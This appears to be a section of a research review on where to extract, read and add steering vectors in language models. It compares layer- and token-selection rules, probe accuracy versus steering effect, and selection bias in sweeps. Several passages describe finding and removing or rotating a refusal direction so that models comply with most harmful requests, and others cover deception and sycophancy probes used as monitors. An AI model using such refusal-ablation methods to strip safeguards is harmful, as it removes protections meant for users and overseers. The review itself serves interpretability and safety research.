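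To test whether a model is committed to an early answer, researchers have to intervene and see whether the answer changes. Cox and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with a version containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer. On the anachronism questions, where the final answer could be read almost perfectly in advance, this changed more than half of the answers in every model. When they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis instead, at most 20% of the answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. So the models mostly didn't need their reasoning to reach an answer, but flawed reasoning could still change it.

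Steering gives evidence on the other side. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, adding or subtracting the pre-reasoning vector at the highest strengths changed between 11% and 79% of tool-calling decisions when the models reasoned first. A vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none. In one case, the user asked for a song and the only tool was a volume control. The unsteered model explained that it couldn't play music, while the steered model reasoned that it should set the volume to 100 and did so. Cox and colleagues also changed many answers by steering, but had little success with the one reasoning model they tried.

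But both studies kept adding the vector while the model wrote, and Cox and colleagues note that this includes the answer tokens. The vector may have pushed the model towards "yes" as it answered, regardless of any earlier decision. Cox and colleagues suggest stopping the steering before the answer begins, but the vector would still influence the reasoning throughout.

Patching could better isolate the early token's effect. Researchers could take two questions with opposite answers, copy the activation at the last token before the reasoning from one to the other, and then let the model reason as usual. If the final answer changed, that activation would have helped determine it. If the model still reached the original answer, it might only have been leaning toward an answer when the reasoning began, or it might have recovered the original answer from the unchanged prompt tokens. Copying activations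 at more of the prompt tokens would help distinguish these explanations, although copying all of them would amount to asking the other question.

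## Does the place that reads best also steer best?

A steering experiment involves three choices of layer and token: where to extract the direction, where to read it with a probe, if one is used, and where to add it to the model's activations. Papers often treat these as one choice.

Steering experiments usually add a direction at the same layer it was extracted from, as *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) does. Sweeping over layers in this way changes the extraction layer and the addition layer together. If one layer steers best, it may supply a better direction, or it may be a better place to add one.

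### Two scores for how accessible an answer is

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tests whether a score computed without steering can predict where steering works. The score uses the logit lens, which compares an activation from an intermediate layer with the model's output vectors to show which word the model would write if the remaining layers did nothing.

For prompts with a one-token answer, such as "Paris is the capital of", Billa computes at each layer:

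linear accessibility = share of prompts where the logit lens ranks the right answer first

nonlinear accessibility = the same share after a small trained network has adjusted the activation

probe gap = nonlinear accessibility − linear accessibility

Billa argues that if both scores are low, the model hasn't yet represented the concept and no method can steer it. If only the nonlinear score is high, the concept is present but doesn't line up with the model's output vectors, so adding a difference-in-means vector does little. If the linear score is high, steering should work.

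In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, the gap was widest for sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,". The nonlinear score passed 50% at layer 1, but the linear score didn't reach 10% until layer 19. The delay was 15 layers for geography and 10 for arithmetic. Two other families, word changes and analogies, had no delay.

The nonlinear score may overstate what the model has computed. It reached 100% for geography, although the model itself answered only 60% of those prompts correctly. The added network probably learned some of the answers during its own training.

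### Results on 24 families of concepts

Billa then compared 24 families of prompts, each with two possible answers and usually about 88 prompts per answer. At each layer, Billa computed the difference-in-means vector for one answer, added it to the prompts with the other answer, and measured how much the probability of the target word rose. Some of the results for Gemma-2-2B were:

| Answers | Highest linear accessibility | Largest rise in probability |
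|---|---|---|
| Plant or animal | 0.489 | 0.038 |
| Europe or Asia | 0.411 | 0.198 |
| Metal or wood | 0.375 | 0.167 |
| Even or odd | 0.265 | 0.006 |
| Solid or liquid | 0.210 | 0.146 |
| Big or small | 0.074 | 0.024 |
| Dangerous or safe | 0.000 | 0.001 |

Across the families, the rank correlation between the two columns was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models, partly because some families are close to zero on both measures. Among families with a linear score above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B, though it was at least 0.84 in the other three. Even and odd numbers are a clear exception. When Billa applied the output vectors to the steering vector, "odd" ranked below 13,000th in the vocabulary, so the vector hardly pointed toward the word it was meant to promote.

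Choosing by the score also gave good layers within a family. The next table shows how much the probability rose in Gemma-2-2B with each of Billa's methods for choosing the layer. Billa excluded the final layer when choosing by the linear score.

| Family | Best layer found by search | Highest linear accessibility | Second-to-last layer | Most accurate probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
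| Word changes | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | not tested |
| Analogies | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | not tested |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

Many researchers steer at the middle layer by default, but that failed here. In a separate comparison, steering at layer 13 raised the probability by at most 0.006, while steering at the recommended layer raised it by 0.157 to 0.386 in four of the five families. The exception was geography, where the recommended layer this time was the final one and steering there did almost nothing. Billa also steered prompts about London towards Paris. Steering at layer 22 made the model complete "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", but steering at layer 13 didn't change its answer.

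Still, always using the second-to-last layer would have worked nearly as well as choosing a layer by its linear accessibility score. The correlation between linear accessibility and steering was 0.51 after Billa controlled for depth, so the score measures more than depth. But in this model, it adds little to the advice to steer at a late layer.

The probe column may be only weak evidence against choosing a layer by probe accuracy. A logistic regression probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, yet its best layer for sequences was almost useless for steering. But only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the target answer, "November", so if the probe had to separate those from the rest, it could have been 98% accurate by always predicting "not November".

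The result does show that accuracy can't identify a good layer when it is high at every layer. Similarly, in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe distinguished two tasks perfectly at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B because the tasks used different words, but intervening had its largest effect at layer 5.

### From one target word to open-ended text

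Billa's test favours late layers because it measures the probability of the next word. With only a few layers left, adding a vector that points at "Paris" raises the probability of "Paris" almost directly. Linear accessibility measures how well activations already point at the right word, so the score and the test measure similar things. The best layers for the five families were 22 to 24, all in the last fifth of the model. Arditi and colleagues excluded that fifth from their search.

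Open-ended steering seems to work best at earlier layers. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) steered three models that accept text, sound and images towards emotions such as joy and anger. The models wrote up to 80 tokens of free text, and a separate classifier scored the emotion in it.

| Model | Layers | Best layer for the probe | Best layer for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
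| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 |

They also applied the logit lens to the Qwen model. Up to layer 22, the word for the target emotion typically ranked around ten-thousandth in the vocabulary, and it entered the top 50 only at layer 23. Linear accessibility would therefore have been about zero at layer 20, where steering worked best. This is good evidence that Billa's rule for choosing a layer doesn't generalize to open-ended emotional text, at least in this model.

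The size of the gap between reading and steering is less certain. Wang and colleagues report that steering in the middle-to-late layers was about 26 times as effective as steering at the probe's best layer, but this compares four steered layers with one. When only one layer was steered at a time, the joy score rose by 0.152 at layer 18 and 0.021 at layer 27, a sevenfold difference, and the 95% confidence interval for layer 18 just included zero. A larger sweep also found layer 18 best for joy. In MiniCPM, steering towards joy had no clear effect even at four layers, so noise may partly explain which layer appeared best for steering. The Qwen probes were also unusual because the researchers trained them on sound or images and tested them on text.

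Bajwa and Poesio found a gap in Llama 3.1 8B for two of their three behaviours:

| Behaviour | Best layer for the probe | Best five layers for steering |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11 to 15 |
| High stakes | 20 | 6 to 10 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 6 to 10 |

They chose the steering layers by how much steering changed the model's judgement of a transcript. The model reads a transcript without the behaviour and answers whether the behaviour is present. With each term standing for the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no":

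effect = (steered − unsteered) / (transcripts with the behaviour − unsteered)

An effect of 1 means that steering moved the model's judgement all the way to what it would be if the behaviour were present. Changing the judgement often didn't change what the model wrote. On real conversations, steering towards high stakes had an effect of 1.34 on the judgement at the highest strength, but the rating of the model's replies rose only from 1.67 to 2.38 on a ten-point scale. For sycophancy, one setting raised the rating of the replies from about 1 to more than 9 while the judgement moved the other way, though the replies became much less coherent. Bajwa and Poesio didn't sweep the layers using generated text, so the best layers for changing what the model writes could be different.

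In some settings, the layer that reads best also steers well. In multiple-choice tests on three models, *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) scored each layer by d′, a measure of how well two classes separate. Steering at the layer with the highest d′ gave a median of 83% of the improvement from steering at the best layer. d′ may be more useful than accuracy for comparing layers because it can keep rising after accuracy reaches 100%.

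In speech recognition models, *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) found correlations between probe accuracy and steering benefit that ranged from −0.29 to 0.64, depending on the model and task. The training objective may also affect whether probing and steering work best at the same layers. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) compares two diffusion language models, which generate text by gradually removing noise. The two models share an architecture but have different training objectives. In one, steering worked best at layers 5 to 7, while the probe performed best at layer 8. In the other, steering worked best at layers 8 to 10, and the study found no gap between probing and steering.

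### Which tokens to steer, and how strongly

Researchers must also choose which tokens receive the vector. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four options, always extracting the vector at the last prompt token. For each option, they set the maximum steering strength to the lowest at which most outputs started to become corrupted or incoherent.

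| Tokens that receive the vector | Maximum strength, Gemma 2B | Maximum strength, Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| All prompt and output tokens | 3 | 3 |

Comparing the options at the same strength would be unfair. In Gemma, a strength of 5 is a tenth of the available range when steering only the last prompt token, but it is past the point where most outputs break down when steering all tokens. A researcher who tested only that strength could conclude that the last prompt token hardly matters and that steering everywhere ruins the text, even if both worked well at suitable strengths. Gao and colleagues therefore raised the strength for each option in 25 equal steps, up to that option's own maximum.

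The number of steered tokens doesn't fully explain the limits, because steering only the last prompt token had the same maximum as steering the output, which could be up to 32 tokens long. Perhaps the model tolerates strong steering of its output because it can still attend to an unaltered prompt. Steering only the output also leaves its first word unchanged, which could matter a lot for refusal.

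Adding the same vector at every token also differs from how an instruction in a prompt changes a model's activations. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) measured these changes and found that their size varied a lot from token to token. Some layers made almost all of their own contribution to the change at the first few tokens of the question. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) steers only a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt, and learns the steering strength together with the vector.

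The best layer for steering can depend on the token. In models that process images, *Line of Sight* (2025) added vectors at the image tokens and found that steering worked better in earlier layers. Zeroing those tokens' activations after layer 12 had almost no effect on the coherence of the output, which suggests that the model had already extracted the information it needed from them. A vector added there later would therefore have little effect, however good its direction.

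The number of steered layers also changes the total push. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) steered a model towards particular authors' writing styles. Steering layers 18 to 20 gave a style accuracy of 36.0%, but steering all 36 layers gave 2.5%. Each vector moved the activation by about a third of its length, and the method used one strength for every layer, so the pushes accumulated. Steering too few layers can also fail. In *Stories in Space* (2026), the effect of steering one layer with probe weights disappeared within a few layers, while steering a range of layers affected the output.

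### Adding a direction at a layer it did not come from

A direction can steer a model at layers other than the one it came from. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave models a passage that contradicted what they had learned in training, and used steering vectors from sparse autoencoder features to get them to answer from the passage. One of the most effective vectors in Gemma-2-9B came from layer 28, and it had a comparably strong effect when added at the last prompt token in earlier layers.

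As with Panickssery and colleagues' layer-13 vectors, the added direction may work at an earlier layer only because the residual stream carries it forward. The result supports choosing the extraction and addition layers separately, but it doesn't show that the concept has the same direction at both.

Zhang and colleagues also searched each of the other layers for the feature most similar to the layer-28 feature. The farther these features were from layer 28, the lower their cosine similarity to the layer-28 feature and the weaker their steering effects tended to be. The researchers estimate that the pattern forms and operates mainly in layers 26 to 29. A direction can therefore be useful at a layer where the model has no closely similar feature.

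### What high probe accuracy justifies

High accuracy on new texts justifies using a probe as a monitor at that site on similar texts. It shows that the activations contain information that distinguishes the classes, but not that the model relies on it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranked sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-9B by how close they were to a truth probe's direction and by how much they affected the model's answers. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that appeared in both changed up to 27% of answers, while removing the same number of features important only to the probe changed 6%.

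A probe's high accuracy doesn't mean that adding its direction will steer the model. Probe weights often steer worse than difference-in-means vectors from the same activations, and sometimes steering requires an entirely different direction. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found a direction that perfectly separated invented names from real ones from layer 5 onwards. Steering with it had little effect on whether the model declined to answer questions about invented names, but steering with a refusal direction did make the model decline. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.12 to 0.20 across four models. In one test, rotating the detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction raised the rate of appropriate refusals from 13% to 60%.

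A confident probe score for a text doesn't mean that steering will work on it. In a medical task, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found a correlation of −0.002 between the probe's confidence on each example and the effect of steering on that example.

Low probe accuracy doesn't rule out steering at a site, because a vector added there can act through later layers. To test a site for steering, researchers have to add the direction there and compare its effect with that of a random vector of the same length. At layer 27 of Qwen2.5-Omni, where the emotion probe was most accurate, the joy vector raised the joy score by 0.021 and a random vector raised it by 0.019.

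## Choosing a layer and token without trying them all

To test a site for steering, researchers add the direction there, generate text and score it. A full sweep repeats this for every combination:

steered runs = layers × token positions × strengths

Trying every combination of 80 layers, five post-instruction tokens and nine strengths takes 3,600 runs. For *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues needed about five minutes on two GPUs to generate 100 answers from Llama 3.3 70B. At that speed, with 100 answers per run, the sweep would take about 300 hours for one concept. Arditi and colleagues needed only about an hour, partly because they scored the first word of each answer and didn't generate the rest.

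Sweeping with probes takes much less compute, because one pass over each text gives the activations at every layer and token, leaving only a small classifier to fit at each site. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) therefore recommends scanning every model's layers instead of trusting a rule of thumb. In its tests on two small, older models, the last layer was never the best for detecting bias, and the best was layer 1 or 2 in five of eight cases, so always using the middle layer would have missed it.

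Probe sweeps become slow when texts are long or labels are hard to get. In Dimofte and colleagues' study of reasoning models, the label at each token is the answer the model gives when forced to stop reasoning there, so each label requires a separate generation.

Shortcuts use the model's activations to rank layers and token positions without testing them all. Billa's accessibility score ranks layers when the concept has a one-word answer, and Davarmanesh and colleagues' attention rule ranks token positions. Other rules apply more widely.

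### Agreement between examples

Difference-in-means averages over many examples, and the average hides how well they agree. Robertson and colleagues measure the agreement directly. They studied 20 concepts, such as humour, evil and an obsession with the Golden Gate Bridge. For each concept, a language model wrote five pairs of opposing instructions, and the model under study answered 100 questions with each. That gives 500 difference vectors per layer, one for each combination of instruction pair and question. At the prompt-end position, they compute:

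prompt-boundary alignment = mean cosine similarity over all pairs of difference vectors

With this many examples, the average cosine between one example's difference and the overall direction is almost exactly the square root of the alignment. An alignment of 0.25 therefore means an average cosine of 0.5, and an alignment of 0.81 means an average cosine of 0.9.

Robertson and colleagues steer with vectors computed from activations averaged over the response tokens, because these steered better than vectors from the prompt-end position. But alignment computed from the response averages failed to identify the most effective layers for most concepts. One likely reason is that the responses contain different words, which affect how well the differences agree, while the prompt-end token is always the same.

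To test the rule, they searched for the best layer and strength with a method that uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next one. Another language model rated the steered answers from 0 to 100 for how strongly they showed the concept and how coherent they were, and the search maximised the average of the two ratings. The search took an average of 13.7 trials to reach 95% of its best score over 50 trials when it covered all layers, and 8.2 when it covered only the 15 best-aligned layers. They report this as an average cut of 39.8% across three models. The best score changed by only 0.16 points on average, so the shorter search rarely gave a worse result.

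The 15 best-aligned layers included the best one for 75% of the combinations of model and concept. The three models have 26, 62 and 80 layers, so 15 layers picked at random would include the best one about a third of the time. The results don't show whether choosing layers by alignment also works better than keeping the middle 15.

The best layer for each concept in Gemma 3 27B ranged from 28 for humour to 49 for a professional tone, but it was between 28 and 34 for 16 of the 20 concepts, and exactly 30 for eight of those. This resembles Raj's finding of a narrow shared region, with a few concepts outside it. The extreme cases may mean little. A professional tone worked best at layer 5 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B and layer 2 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B, perhaps because chat models already write formally, so almost any layer gives a good score.

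Restricting the search noticeably hurt the result for 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept. For the Golden Gate Bridge in Gemma 2 2B, alignment peaked in the early layers, but steering worked best at layers 24 and 25. Those layers were not among the 15, so the restricted search lost about nine points.

Robertson and colleagues found that such failures mostly occur when alignment at the prompt-end position and alignment of the response averages vary across layers in unrelated ways. If the correlation between the two is below 0.2, they search the 15 best layers by each measure, usually 20 to 25 layers in total. This halved the number of failures to four, but in a 26-layer model it means searching almost every layer.

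### Concepts whose direction depends on the question

Some concepts took many more trials than others, even with the shorter list of layers. Robertson and colleagues explain part of this with a second measure, concept granularity:

granularity = mean cosine between differences for the same question / mean cosine between all differences

Granularity is this ratio averaged over the layers. Suppose that at each layer the differences have an average cosine of 0.6 when they come from the same question and 0.5 overall. The granularity is then 1.2. Different instructions give roughly the same direction for any one question, but the direction changes from question to question, so a single steering vector fits no question very well.

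The ratio can also fall below 1, as it did for hallucination in Gemma 3 27B (0.73). Two differences for the same question always come from different instruction pairs, while two differences for different questions come from the same instruction pair a fifth of the time. A low ratio therefore suggests that the wording of the instructions changes the direction more than the question does.

Concepts with higher granularity reached lower best scores (correlation −0.46) and needed more trials (correlation 0.37 or 0.44, depending on the type of correlation). Granularity predicts the best score only roughly, since a correlation of −0.46 accounts for about a fifth of the variation. It can help estimate how many trials to plan for and whether better instructions are likely to help, but not which layer to choose. When Robertson and colleagues reweighted the instruction pairs for eight concepts, the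 new vectors had a cosine above 0.99 with the old ones and steered no better.

### Separation between the classes

*Sweep Less, Steer More* ranks layers by d′, which doesn't need matched pairs. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues project every training activation onto the difference-in-means direction at its layer, then compute:

d′ = distance between the two class means / typical scatter within a class

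On multiple-choice questions, testing five strengths at each of the top three layers recovered a median of 97% of the possible improvement. This took 15 steered runs, instead of the 110 needed to test all 22 layers. When the models wrote open-ended answers, the top three layers recovered a median of 90% to 100%, depending on whether the vectors came from the response average, the last response token or the last prompt token.

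Some individual results were worse than the medians. Steering Gemma 2 9B on hallucination raised the score from 32% to 96% at the best layer, but only to 76% at the best of the three top-ranked layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering towards sycophancy at the top-ranked layer lowered the score from 86% to 82%, a difference of two answers on 50 test questions.

Alignment and d′ can rank the same layers differently. Suppose each example's difference is a shared vector of length 1 plus a vector of length 2 that is perpendicular to the shared vector and to every other example's extra vector. Alignment is then only 0.2, the cosine between any two differences. But d′ measures positions only along the shared direction, so the perpendicular parts don't lower it. When the questions cover many topics, alignment can instead be high while d′ is low. Differences in topic may scatter the activations along the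 direction, which lowers d′. Alignment is computed after subtracting activations for the same question under opposing instructions, so that scatter cancels.

### Loud tokens and loud layers

Both of these rules rank layers after the researcher has chosen a token. Dimofte and colleagues propose a score for tokens as well, which needs no labels. It uses the Jacobian lens, or J-Lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026. Unlike the logit lens, the J-Lens doesn't compare an activation directly with the output vectors. It first multiplies the activation by a matrix, called the average Jacobian, that estimates how a small change at that layer would change the final layer:

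J-Lens probabilities = softmax(output vectors × average Jacobian × activation)

J-Lens loudness = log(sum of these probabilities over a list of words for the concept)

For movement on a grid, the list for GPT-OSS-20B has 446 tokens, including "left", its translations and arrows. The loudness is −0.7 if those tokens have a total probability of 50%, and −4.6 if they have 1%. The loudest layer is the one with the highest average loudness over all tokens, and the loudest tokens are the ones with the highest loudness at that layer.

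To check the choice of layer, Dimofte and colleagues trained probes at nearly every layer to predict which of four moves the model would make next. The table gives the probes' accuracy at the loudest tokens.

| Model and probe | Middle layer | Loudest layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, linear | 79.8% (layer 12) | 80.0% (layer 15) | 81.8% (layer 17) |
| GPT-OSS-20B, small network | 84.6% (layer 12) | 85.7% (layer 15) | 87.3% (layer 17) |
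| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, linear | 49.9% (layer 20) | 50.6% (layer 27) | 50.6% (layers 19 and 27) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, small network | 59.5% (layer 20) | 62.6% (layer 27) | 62.6% (layer 27) |

The loudest layer and the middle layer were both on the plateau where accuracy is high, and Dimofte and colleagues say that choosing the loudest layer doesn't clearly improve on choosing the middle one for this signal.

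The choice of token made a much larger difference. Probes at loud tokens were more accurate than probes at random tokens in every layer, by 12 to 16 percentage points in GPT-OSS-20B and by up to 25 in Qwen. Part of that gap comes from training on loud tokens, but a linear probe trained only on random tokens in GPT-OSS-20B was also more accurate at loud tokens (75.1%) than at random ones (65.5%).

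Dimofte and colleagues found that probe accuracy still rose with loudness after they removed words such as "left" and "up" and the two tokens on either side, so loud tokens are useful even where the model isn't writing a move. Many of the remaining loud tokens were digits, brackets and arrows in coordinates, written while the model traced a path through the grid. Loudness for words about the grid's contents didn't predict how well probes could read the next move, so the score isn't just a measure of how informative a token is in general.

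Using the punctuation at the end of each sentence is simpler than finding the loudest token, and it worked nearly as well. When the researchers kept one token per sentence in GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe trained and tested on this punctuation was 58.0% accurate, compared with 60.6% for one trained and tested on the loudest tokens. The punctuation probe did much worse on other tokens, but that doesn't matter if a researcher always uses the punctuation.

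Dimofte and colleagues list several limits. They studied only two models in one environment, with one signal that probes could read well. They planned a second test on the contents of the grid, but it was inconclusive because linear probes stayed near chance. They also checked the method with a label from the grid, whether the goal is to the left or right, but this label is correlated with the model's next move. In Qwen, they measured loudness at only nine layers. Their word lists contain many false positives. They expect the score to work better for narrow signals than for broad ones.

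Fitting the J-Lens takes most of the computing time, but researchers only need to do it once per model. The method also needs a concept that has its own words. For a concept like deception, the model may carry the information at tokens where it isn't about to write any word on the list.

### Comparing activations instead of answers

Siu, Crispino and colleagues designed *COSMIC* for models whose refusals don't start with a familiar phrase. As in the earlier refusal search, they extract a candidate at every layer from each of the last five tokens. They then measure whether adding the candidate makes activations on harmless prompts resemble those on harmful prompts, and whether removing it does the reverse:

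score = cosine(harmless with candidate added, harmful) + cosine(harmful with candidate removed, harmless)

Each term in COSMIC's score compares mean activations at the first output token, using only the 10% of layers where harmful and harmless prompts differ most. COSMIC doesn't need a list of refusal phrases, but it still has to run the model with every candidate.

In one test, a system prompt made the models refuse everything, so we could no longer tell from their answers which candidate controlled refusal. When the system prompt was applied only to the prompts used to compare candidates, COSMIC chose the same layer and token as it did without it in 10 of 12 cases. When it was also applied to the prompts used to extract the directions, the directions often got worse. In Qwen2.5 72B, removing the chosen direction then made the model comply with 17% of harmful requests, compared with 89%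 when the extraction prompts didn't include the system prompt. We should expect a drop like this, because the model refuses both sets of extraction prompts, so the difference between their activations contains little information about refusal.

The study also ran Arditi and colleagues' selection method on the same models. The table shows which token, counted from the end, and which layer each method chose. The last column is for COSMIC with affine editing, which resets the activation's component along the direction to its average on harmless prompts at only one layer. The methods in the first two columns remove the component at every layer.

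| Model | Arditi and colleagues' selection | COSMIC | COSMIC, affine editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | fifth, layer 12 | last, layer 11 | last, layer 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | fifth, layer 11 | fifth, layer 10 | second, layer 14 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | fifth, layer 25 | fifth, layer 25 | last, layer 32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | last, layer 15 | last, layer 15 | fourth, layer 19 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | third, layer 50 | third, layer 49 | last, layer 57 |
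| Gemma 7B | last, layer 14 | fourth, layer 14 | last, layer 18 |
| Gemma 2 9B | last, layer 23 | second, layer 23 | second, layer 24 |

The first two methods always chose layers within one of each other, even though one scores words and the other scores activations. They chose different tokens in three of the seven models. Changing the type of edit shifted the chosen layer by up to eight layers, so the best site depends partly on how the researcher plans to use the direction.

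COSMIC assumes that the main difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts is refusal. If part of the difference is harmfulness or topic, a candidate direction that changes those would also score well. The search also always returns a direction, whether or not that direction controls refusal. In Gemma 2 27B, it chose a direction from layer 0, and removing it didn't make the model comply with any harmful requests.

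### Comparing candidates with each other

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, choose a direction without testing any of them. Their steering method rotates activations within a plane, and it needs one direction for the whole model. They compute a candidate from the final input token at two points in each layer, then keep the one that is most similar to the others:

score of a candidate = its mean cosine similarity with the candidates from all layers

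Choosing the candidate with the highest mean cosine similarity to all the candidates makes sense if each is a noisy copy of one true direction, because that candidate is then probably the least noisy. But directions tend to drift from layer to layer. Suppose a model has 31 layers, with one candidate per layer, and the cosine between two candidates is 0.9 to the power of the number of layers between them. The middle layer then has a mean cosine of 0.49 with all the candidates, while the first and last layers have 0.31, so the rule picks the middle layer whatever the concept is. Gangloff's vectors from random groups of texts drifted at the same rate as vectors for real concepts, so the rule could choose a layer for those too.

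Vu and Nguyen say that choosing by hand might give better results, but that they wanted to study control rather than maximise performance. They also leave out a spike in the signal near the final layer, which they think reflects a last filtering step before the model outputs a word.

Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, use the same rule to choose the direction, then add a rule for where to apply it. At each layer, they project the mean activation of each class onto the chosen direction, and they steer only if the two results have opposite signs:

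(harmful mean · direction) × (harmless mean · direction) < 0

Dang and Ngo call this discriminative layer selection. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, their method made the model comply with 74% of harmful requests, compared with 39% for the better of two versions of Angular Steering. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two did equally well. Dang and Ngo also corrected the rotation so that it keeps each activation's length, and they report much worse results when they dropped either change.

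The rule assumes that zero is a natural midpoint between the classes. An activation also contains components that have nothing to do with the concept, and these can shift both class means the same way. Suppose the scatter within each class is 1 at three layers:

| Harmless mean | Harmful mean | d′ | Opposite signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 4 | no |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | yes |

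Ranking by d′ would select the first layer, where the classes are farthest apart. The sign rule would skip that layer and select the third for steering, where the classes overlap almost completely. Subtracting the midpoint between the classes before applying the rule wouldn't fix it, because every layer where the classes differ at all along the direction would then pass.

### The best of several hundred candidates

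Whichever way researchers score the candidates, the winner usually looks better than it is. Suppose all 160 candidates from a model with 32 layers and five tokens have a true success rate of 50%, and a researcher tests each on 100 prompts. Chance alone gives each result a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best candidate will score about 63% on average, although it is no better than the rest. For m equally good candidates whose scores have normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ:

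expected lead of the best candidate ≤ σ × √(2 × ln m)

The best candidate's lead grows slowly with the number of candidates. With 400 candidates, the best would score about 65%. Testing each on four times as many prompts would halve the lead. Neighbouring layers share much of their noise, so the effect in a real sweep is probably smaller than in this example.

Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured the effect in models of brain recordings. They probed each model at several internal stages and compared two ways of choosing the stage:

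selection penalty = best test score at any stage − test score at the stage chosen on validation data

Across 36 comparisons, the penalty averaged 0.034 and reached 0.191. In nine of them, choosing on the test data reversed the conclusion about whether an inner stage beat the model's output. The comparisons didn't use language models, but the same problem arises in any sweep over layers.

The remedy is to choose the layer and token on one set of data and report the result on another. Hundia and colleagues rank layers on the training data, choose the strength on validation data and use the test data only for the final score. Bajwa and Poesio choose their probe layer by cross-validation within the training data, so the choice can't favour any of their evaluation sets. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) chooses the layer and strength on some concepts and scores them on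 others, which also tests whether the choice carries over to new concepts.

Robertson and colleagues extract vectors from one set of questions and test them on another, but they use the same 100 test questions to run the search and to report its best score. Their best scores are therefore probably a little too high. The bias matters less for the number of trials they saved, because it affects both searches.

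Researchers need to test a direction on prompts that differ in format and wording, as well as on fresh prompts from the same source. A direction that captures only the final punctuation, as in Llorente-Saguer's example, will do just as well on the fresh prompts as on the original ones.

### What a paper should report

Many of the comparisons between papers in this field are hard to interpret because the papers leave out small details about the site. Four would help most:

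- The exact token, written out as text, with its position in that model's template. If the direction comes from several tokens, the paper should give the span and the pooling rule.
- The layer and the total number of layers, whether the count starts at 0 or 1, and whether the activation comes from the start or the end of the layer. A figure caption in *Stories in Space* warns that the layer numbers in the figure's title are off by one.
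- Results at the neighbouring layers and tokens, including the cosine similarity between their directions and the chosen one. A site that works only if every neighbour fails may be a lucky result or an indexing error.
- The number of sites and strengths tried, and the result on data that played no part in choosing among them.
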